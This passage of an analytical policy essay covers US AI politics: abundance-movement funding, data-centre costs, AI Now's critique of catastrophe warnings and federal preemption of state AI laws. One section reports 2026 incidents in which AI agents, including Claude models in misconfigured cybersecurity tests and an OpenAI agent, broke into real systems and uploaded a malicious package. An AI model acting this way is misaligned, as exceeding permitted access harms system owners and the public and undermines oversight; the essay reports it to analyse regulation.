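The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, also says that large technology companies have funded several abundance groups. It points to Next American Era, a new group led by Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle. The New Republic reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a $120 million abundance fund, half of it from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. It also reports that a trade group funded by Amazon, Google and OpenAI sponsored the movement's 2025 conference.

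These ties do not show that the money produced the ideas, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of research on catastrophic AI risk, including work behind proposals that AI companies dislike.

### The reply from abundance advocates

Abundance advocates are open about their interest in AI. Derek Thompson has said he hopes AI's energy demands will be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy", meaning that data centres would supply the political pressure and the money for a cleaner grid that everyone needs. Ezra Klein has said that one aim of his book with Thompson was to repair "a dysfunctional relationship that has emerged between liberals and technology". The Foundation for American Innovation, an allied think tank, argues that data centres could become "the anchors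 of a much bigger, cheaper grid". The Revolving Door Project collected these quotations to discredit the movement, but together they make a reasonable argument.

The weak point in Thompson's argument is the word "clean", because the energy could come from gas. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another allied think tank, favours an "all of the above" energy policy and has proposed ways to speed up gas pipelines for data centres. But IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026) called for rules that would stop presidents from cancelling projects they dislike, after the Trump administration had blocked offshore wind farms. Those rules would protect renewable energy as well as data centres.

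The abundance movement is also less united on AI than its critics suggest. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted its 2025 conference, recalled being asked for the abundance position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that."

### Electricity bills, jobs and the new permitting law

Whether a data centre raises other people's bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new equipment. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, which works out to $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours. If the grid has enough spare capacity, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 million megawatt-hours, and the fixed cost falls to about $83 per megawatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on plants and power lines, and all customers pay equally, it rises to about $117.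 In this example, bills go up only if the new equipment costs more than $200 million a year, or if the utility gives the data centre a discount.

Both outcomes occur. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle consultancy reported in 2025 that rising demand had tended to lower states' average electricity prices in recent years. But supply was short in PJM, the wholesale market that serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and households cover part of the bill. In June 2025 its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that $14.7 billion annual bill to existing and expected data centres. The accountability groups are therefore right about regions where the grid is full, but not about the whole country.

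AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections* asks states to make data centres that can use more than 20 megawatts pay directly for the transmission costs they cause.

The evidence on jobs supports the critics. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that building a typical data centre could employ about 1,500 people at its peak, but running one took only about 50. Property taxes can still make the project worthwhile for a county, unless the county waives them. A $50 million tax exemption for a data centre with 50 permanent jobs costs $1 million per job, which is why AI Now wants to cap such subsidies.

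The dispute came to a vote in late 2026, when Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December. The law limits lawsuits and environmental reviews for infrastructure projects and makes permits harder to cancel. It is also meant to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that 46 House Democrats supported the law and most opposed it. Fifteen Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted for it.

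A sponsor's office estimates that, under the payment rule, data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under earlier policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). If that is right, the country's largest permitting reform in decades also reduces the cost to the public that critics of abundance warned about. Regulators still have to apply the rule, and Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects companies to lobby over the details.

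The law does less for people who object to having a data centre nearby. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026) warns that it could make such projects harder for Utah residents to fight. This part of the disagreement would remain even if data centres paid all their costs, because it is about who may refuse them. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt new AI data centres nationally until Congress passes safeguards. Maine's legislature approved the first statewide halt, but the state's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it, according to Deceleration's *100 Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center Approvals*.

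### The case against frontier-risk framing

The AI Now Institute thinks that people who warn of catastrophe end up advertising for the industry. Anyone who says a company's next model could threaten humanity also tells investors it will be extremely powerful. Politicians who believe the warning may decide that the United States must build such a model before China does, and so help the companies instead of restraining them. Meanwhile, Congress has less time for people whom ordinary software is already harming. AI Now even says that those most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone.

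Amba Kak makes the arms race complaint more briefly in AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan to Mix Tech Industry Wishlist*, predicting that officials will respond "But what about China?" when asked about jobs, air, water and children.

AI Now sees warnings about extinction as marketing, but Public Citizen uses them as another reason to regulate. Tanglis and O'Grady open their lobbying report with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could outlast humanity, and they also cite a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

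### The forecast and the 2026 record

AI Now's argument combines a forecast about AI with a claim about who benefits from fear of it. For the forecast, it relied on a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. AI Now added that talk of AGI hid "the shallowness of today's AI models".

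Later results have undercut the description of models as shallow. AI Now dismissed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as a narrow test. The best score on it was 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. AI Now could reasonably answer that exam questions have known solutions, but the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem in mathematics since 1859, had none until researchers proved it with AI that same month. That proof is hard to reconcile with the view, held by scholars AI Now had cited, that large models can only remix what people have already created.

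The researchers in the survey may still have been right, because they were judging whether scaling would be enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing power had. AI Now mistakenly treated doubts about one route to AGI as evidence that AI would remain weak.

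In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, also began breaking into real systems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four such cases from its cybersecurity tests. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

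In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

These incidents fell far short of the catastrophes that frontier-safety groups fear, but they undermine AI Now's contrast between the all-powerful AI that those groups warn about and the flawed AI that exists. The agents were flawed, yet still capable enough to break into protected systems when they should not have. The incidents also strengthen AI Now's case for outside oversight, since Anthropic had set up its own tests wrongly and Australia did not learn of the breach for three months.

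### Who benefits from the warnings

AI Now's claim about power does not depend on its forecast. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* said that its warning about the industry's path held "whether or not the technology even works well". If anything, better models make the claim stronger, because a company that controls a system able to do expert work has more power than one that controls a mediocre chatbot. AI Now's later work on data centres uses this stronger part of the argument. It covers who pays for transmission lines and whether taxpayers would rescue AI companies, and neither question depends on how near AGI is.

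The narrower claim, that warnings of catastrophe help the industry, has mixed support. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing its hacking ability. The announcement was bound to impress customers as well as alarm them. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The warning could be largely true and still be good publicity. By June Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards.

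The evidence is better on whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Congress has limited time, however, and the forecasts of an early law on the most powerful models leave out discrimination, which suggests that AI Now's worry applies better to legislators than to voters.

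Frontier-safety groups reply that many of the people giving warnings have no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and AI companies have fought several bills based on those concerns. Some of these groups have also adopted part of the corporate accountability programme. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, organised a declaration calling for human control of AI and no AI monopolies. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Public Citizen's founder, Ralph Nader, according to Particle News' *Broad Coalition Unveils ProHuman AI Declaration*.

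AI Now and frontier-safety groups can sign a declaration together more easily than they can agree on a bill to break up the industry. If separating cloud companies from model developers led to more competing developers, those developers might race harder and be more difficult to supervise. A frontier-safety group could therefore prefer a few large companies under strict control, which AI Now would regard as giving up on the main problem.

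## The record on frontier safety bills and federal preemption

In 2024, a California bill about dangerous models, rather than market structure, tested relations between the two camps. SB 1047, from State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have required developers to test their most advanced models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as by carrying out cyberattacks on infrastructure or helping make biological weapons, and to add safeguards against those harms. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

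Of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund worried mainly about catastrophes, while Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, worried mainly about the companies' power. Its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a check on Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Scott Wiener's office. The bill would also have created a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups, so they could have rented less computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

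The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom said the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them for high-risk decisions. His reasoning is close to the civil rights groups' view that rules should depend on how people use a system. But he had no such bill to sign, because AB 2930, a bill on algorithmic discrimination, had stalled in the legislature a month earlier.

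Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It relies on disclosure, requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it also requires them to protect whistleblowers. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored this bill too. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

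In June 2026 AI Now, despite its dislike of warnings about catastrophe, joined Public Citizen and Data & Society in signing Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders that cites the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks. The signatories accepted audits and reporting rules for frontier developers as legitimate proposals but objected that the rules "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". Signing a joint letter commits a group to less than writing its own report does, but these signatures suggest that the groups object to frontier bills mainly when the bills are weak or come at the expense of other protections.

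### The ten-year moratorium

The bigger fight was over whether states could enforce AI laws at all. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A few days earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had called the ban's scope "sweeping" in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Some members said Congress would write them later, but Public Citizen (2025) replied that there was no bill, timeline or plan.

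Senate Republicans wanted to pass the budget bill with a simple majority, under rules that exclude provisions with little effect on the budget. The Commerce Committee therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, so states would have to choose between the money and enforcing their AI laws.

On 12 June the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) and 59 other organisations, including Public Citizen, the NAACP and the ACLU, urged senators to remove the moratorium entirely because it "cannot be saved through edits". They warned that Colorado, Washington and Virginia might be unable to enforce their testing or accuracy standards for face recognition. Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico would lose laws requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI.

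Their most serious warning was that the moratorium could block states from applying laws that don't mention AI. States have their own civil rights and consumer protection laws, which often go further than federal law. Massachusetts, for example, forbids landlords to reject tenants for using housing vouchers, and Mary Louis relied on both state and federal law when she sued SafeRent. Under the moratorium, a screening company could have argued that the state could no longer apply such a law to its scores, because doing so would regulate an automated decision system.

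The House text exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable software. This would probably have preserved many ordinary discrimination claims. But the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that it covered scores from simple statistical models, which made it hard to say what software would count as comparable. The Leadership Conference thought the ban could reach any computerised system. A court might well have rejected that reading, but a tenant or a state attorney general would have had to win that argument before the discrimination claim could be heard.

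On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed and the moratorium had clearly lost. The groups shared the victory with others. Public Citizen credited an alliance that included Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals.

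### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The groups organised against this version too, in letters such as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The bill text that negotiators released on 7 December did not preempt state AI laws.

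Four days later Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funds for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws*, Maya Wiley replied that her coalition could "never support a ban on local protections while there are no federal safeguards." She also predicted that the order would fail in court.

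A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump's executive order relied on lawsuits and money. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite his warning. Colorado replaced its AI Act after the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit, but its legislators had already delayed the act in 2025 under business pressure, so the order may have made less difference there than the timing suggests.

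### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The next proposal for preemption came partly from a Democrat. In May 2025, Trahan (2025) had called the moratorium "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", but agreed in the same speech that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers. A year later, she was negotiating with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House's AI task force.

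The groups tried to stop the talks before negotiators produced a text. On 21 May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the largest technology companies, and more than 40 other organisations urged Trahan to "walk away from these negotiations". Public Citizen and Demand Progress signed alongside two frontier-safety groups, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute.

Trahan and Obernolte published the draft anyway on 4 June, as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal oversight of frontier developers in exchange for limits on the states. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan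 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also provided for independent organisations to verify developers' safety work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people used or deployed those models. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could enforce. But a California law that makes developers summarise their training data would lose its force.

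On 18 June, more than 130 organisations convened by Demand Progress asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. They argued that the line between development and deployment could not be maintained, because developers prevent dangerous behaviour mainly through training. If a state bars chatbots from explaining how to build a bioweapon, the developer has to change the chatbot's training and could then claim that the state was regulating development. Critics of a California child-safety bill had already made a similar complaint, although that bill was about deploying and operating chatbots.

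This argument is a better guide to whether lawsuits will be filed than to who will win them. The word "specifically" would probably protect a general ban on lending discrimination, even if a bank had to retrain its model to comply. The signatories also listed state laws that require self-driving cars to obey traffic rules, which look like rules on deployment rather than development. But, as they pointed out, "Preemption does not have to win in court to win." A state attorney general with a small budget may drop a good case rather than spend years arguing about what counts as development.

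### The narrower bill and the federal agencies

Few leaders in either party defended the draft. The House Democratic commission rejected it, and Roll Call reported that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for an AI bill. Trahan and Obernolte reworked the draft's parts on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act.

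The new bill would block new state duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place general laws, rules for companies that use AI and protections for children. These limits satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had signed the June 2025 letter against the moratorium and opposed the Trahan–Obernolte draft. The group called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" (Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

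Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption clause. The clause would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors meant to check companies' safety work would take years to establish. It also had no expiry date. In that respect the narrower bill was harsher on states than the draft, which would have restored their powers after three years.

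LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force.

Federal officials meanwhile kept looking for ways to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's original AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC lacked the authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC has the stronger argument because a policy statement does not bind courts, though a company could still cite it when challenging a state law.

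The administration has preferred voluntary safety measures. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, and six of them have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord cannot override state law, so the groups do not have to fight it over preemption. But it does not give injured people a new right to sue, one of the Leadership Conference's main demands. Even Public Knowledge, the group most open to a compromise on preemption, has argued that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails".

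### What a patchwork costs

Supporters of a national standard argue that it would be clearer for companies and safer for the public. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and his office presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan puts more weight on safety. She told reporters in June that there was an "urgent need" for federal rules on frontier AI and that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

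The Institute for Law & AI adds that without a statute, officials have to improvise. It points to a case in which the government, apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for frontier models and gave the affected company no due process. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but not necessarily a reason to stop states from acting too.

Public Citizen responded to concerns about cost by arguing that AI companies were thriving under state laws. In May 2025 it cited valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $61.5 billion for Anthropic. These valuations show that investors expected large profits, but they are weak evidence of compliance costs, especially for smaller firms. Several of the most demanding state laws had also not yet taken effect.

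The cost of complying with several states' laws depends on how much the laws overlap and who has to follow them. Suppose a frontier developer spends $2 million a year complying with California's rules. If New York and Illinois accept the same documents with $100,000 of extra work each, the total is $2.2 million. If each state requires separate work of the same size, the total is $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. But a firm with $5 million in revenue that sells hiring software in ten states, and spends $50,000 on each state's rules, would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance.

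Demand Progress and its co-signatories say that states have deliberately harmonised their laws. That is largely true of frontier laws, since New York rewrote its bill to resemble California's, but less true of hiring laws, where New York City requires a bias audit and Colorado will require disclosure. The case for a single national rule is therefore stronger for laws on the use of AI, which the June draft left to the states, than for frontier laws, which it would have preempted.

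Supporters can reply that they also worry about future laws. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone. Republicans made this complaint in the title of a September 2025 House hearing, "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The complaint is more about California's influence than the cost of complying with many different laws, and it would apply even if only one state regulated AI.

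### Whether the groups have hardened

Civil rights groups used to accept some preemption. In 2022 the Lawyers' Committee supported the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have overridden many state privacy laws in exchange for a federal ban on discriminatory uses of personal data.

The Leadership Conference's statements in 2025 left room for a similar trade. In September the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) objected to preempting state laws "in favor of weaker federal ones", and Wiley's statement in December rejected a ban on state laws while federal safeguards were missing. Both objections would be weaker if Congress passed a strong law. But in July 2026 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked the House Democratic commission for "the exclusion of any preemption language", while also asking for a comprehensive federal law.

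Read literally, this is a firmer position. It may partly be a bargaining position, since the coalition was writing to friendly lawmakers who had not yet produced a bill, and it had no reason to offer concessions early. But the change also makes sense because federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since 2025. A federal civil rights standard that depended on those agencies would be less useful than it seemed in 2022, while state attorneys general and private lawsuits have become more important.

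The wider coalition's position has hardened less. The June 2026 letter, which AI Now and Public Citizen signed, left open the possibility of accepting preemption if Congress offered "far stronger protections" than the state laws it would override. Public Knowledge accepted a trade limited to catastrophic risk. The civil rights groups would lose little directly from that trade, because the state frontier laws do not address discrimination, but it could make preemption easier to include in the next bill.

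Trahan's floor is the most likely basis for agreement. The Leadership Conference's wording would exclude it if taken literally, but the June letter asked for exactly this kind of law. It would be hard to decide which state laws count as more protective. If federal law required developers to report all serious incidents within 15 days, a state might require reports within three days but only when someone had died. A court could reasonably call either rule stronger. A floor would also make the bill much less appealing to Republicans and companies, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law.
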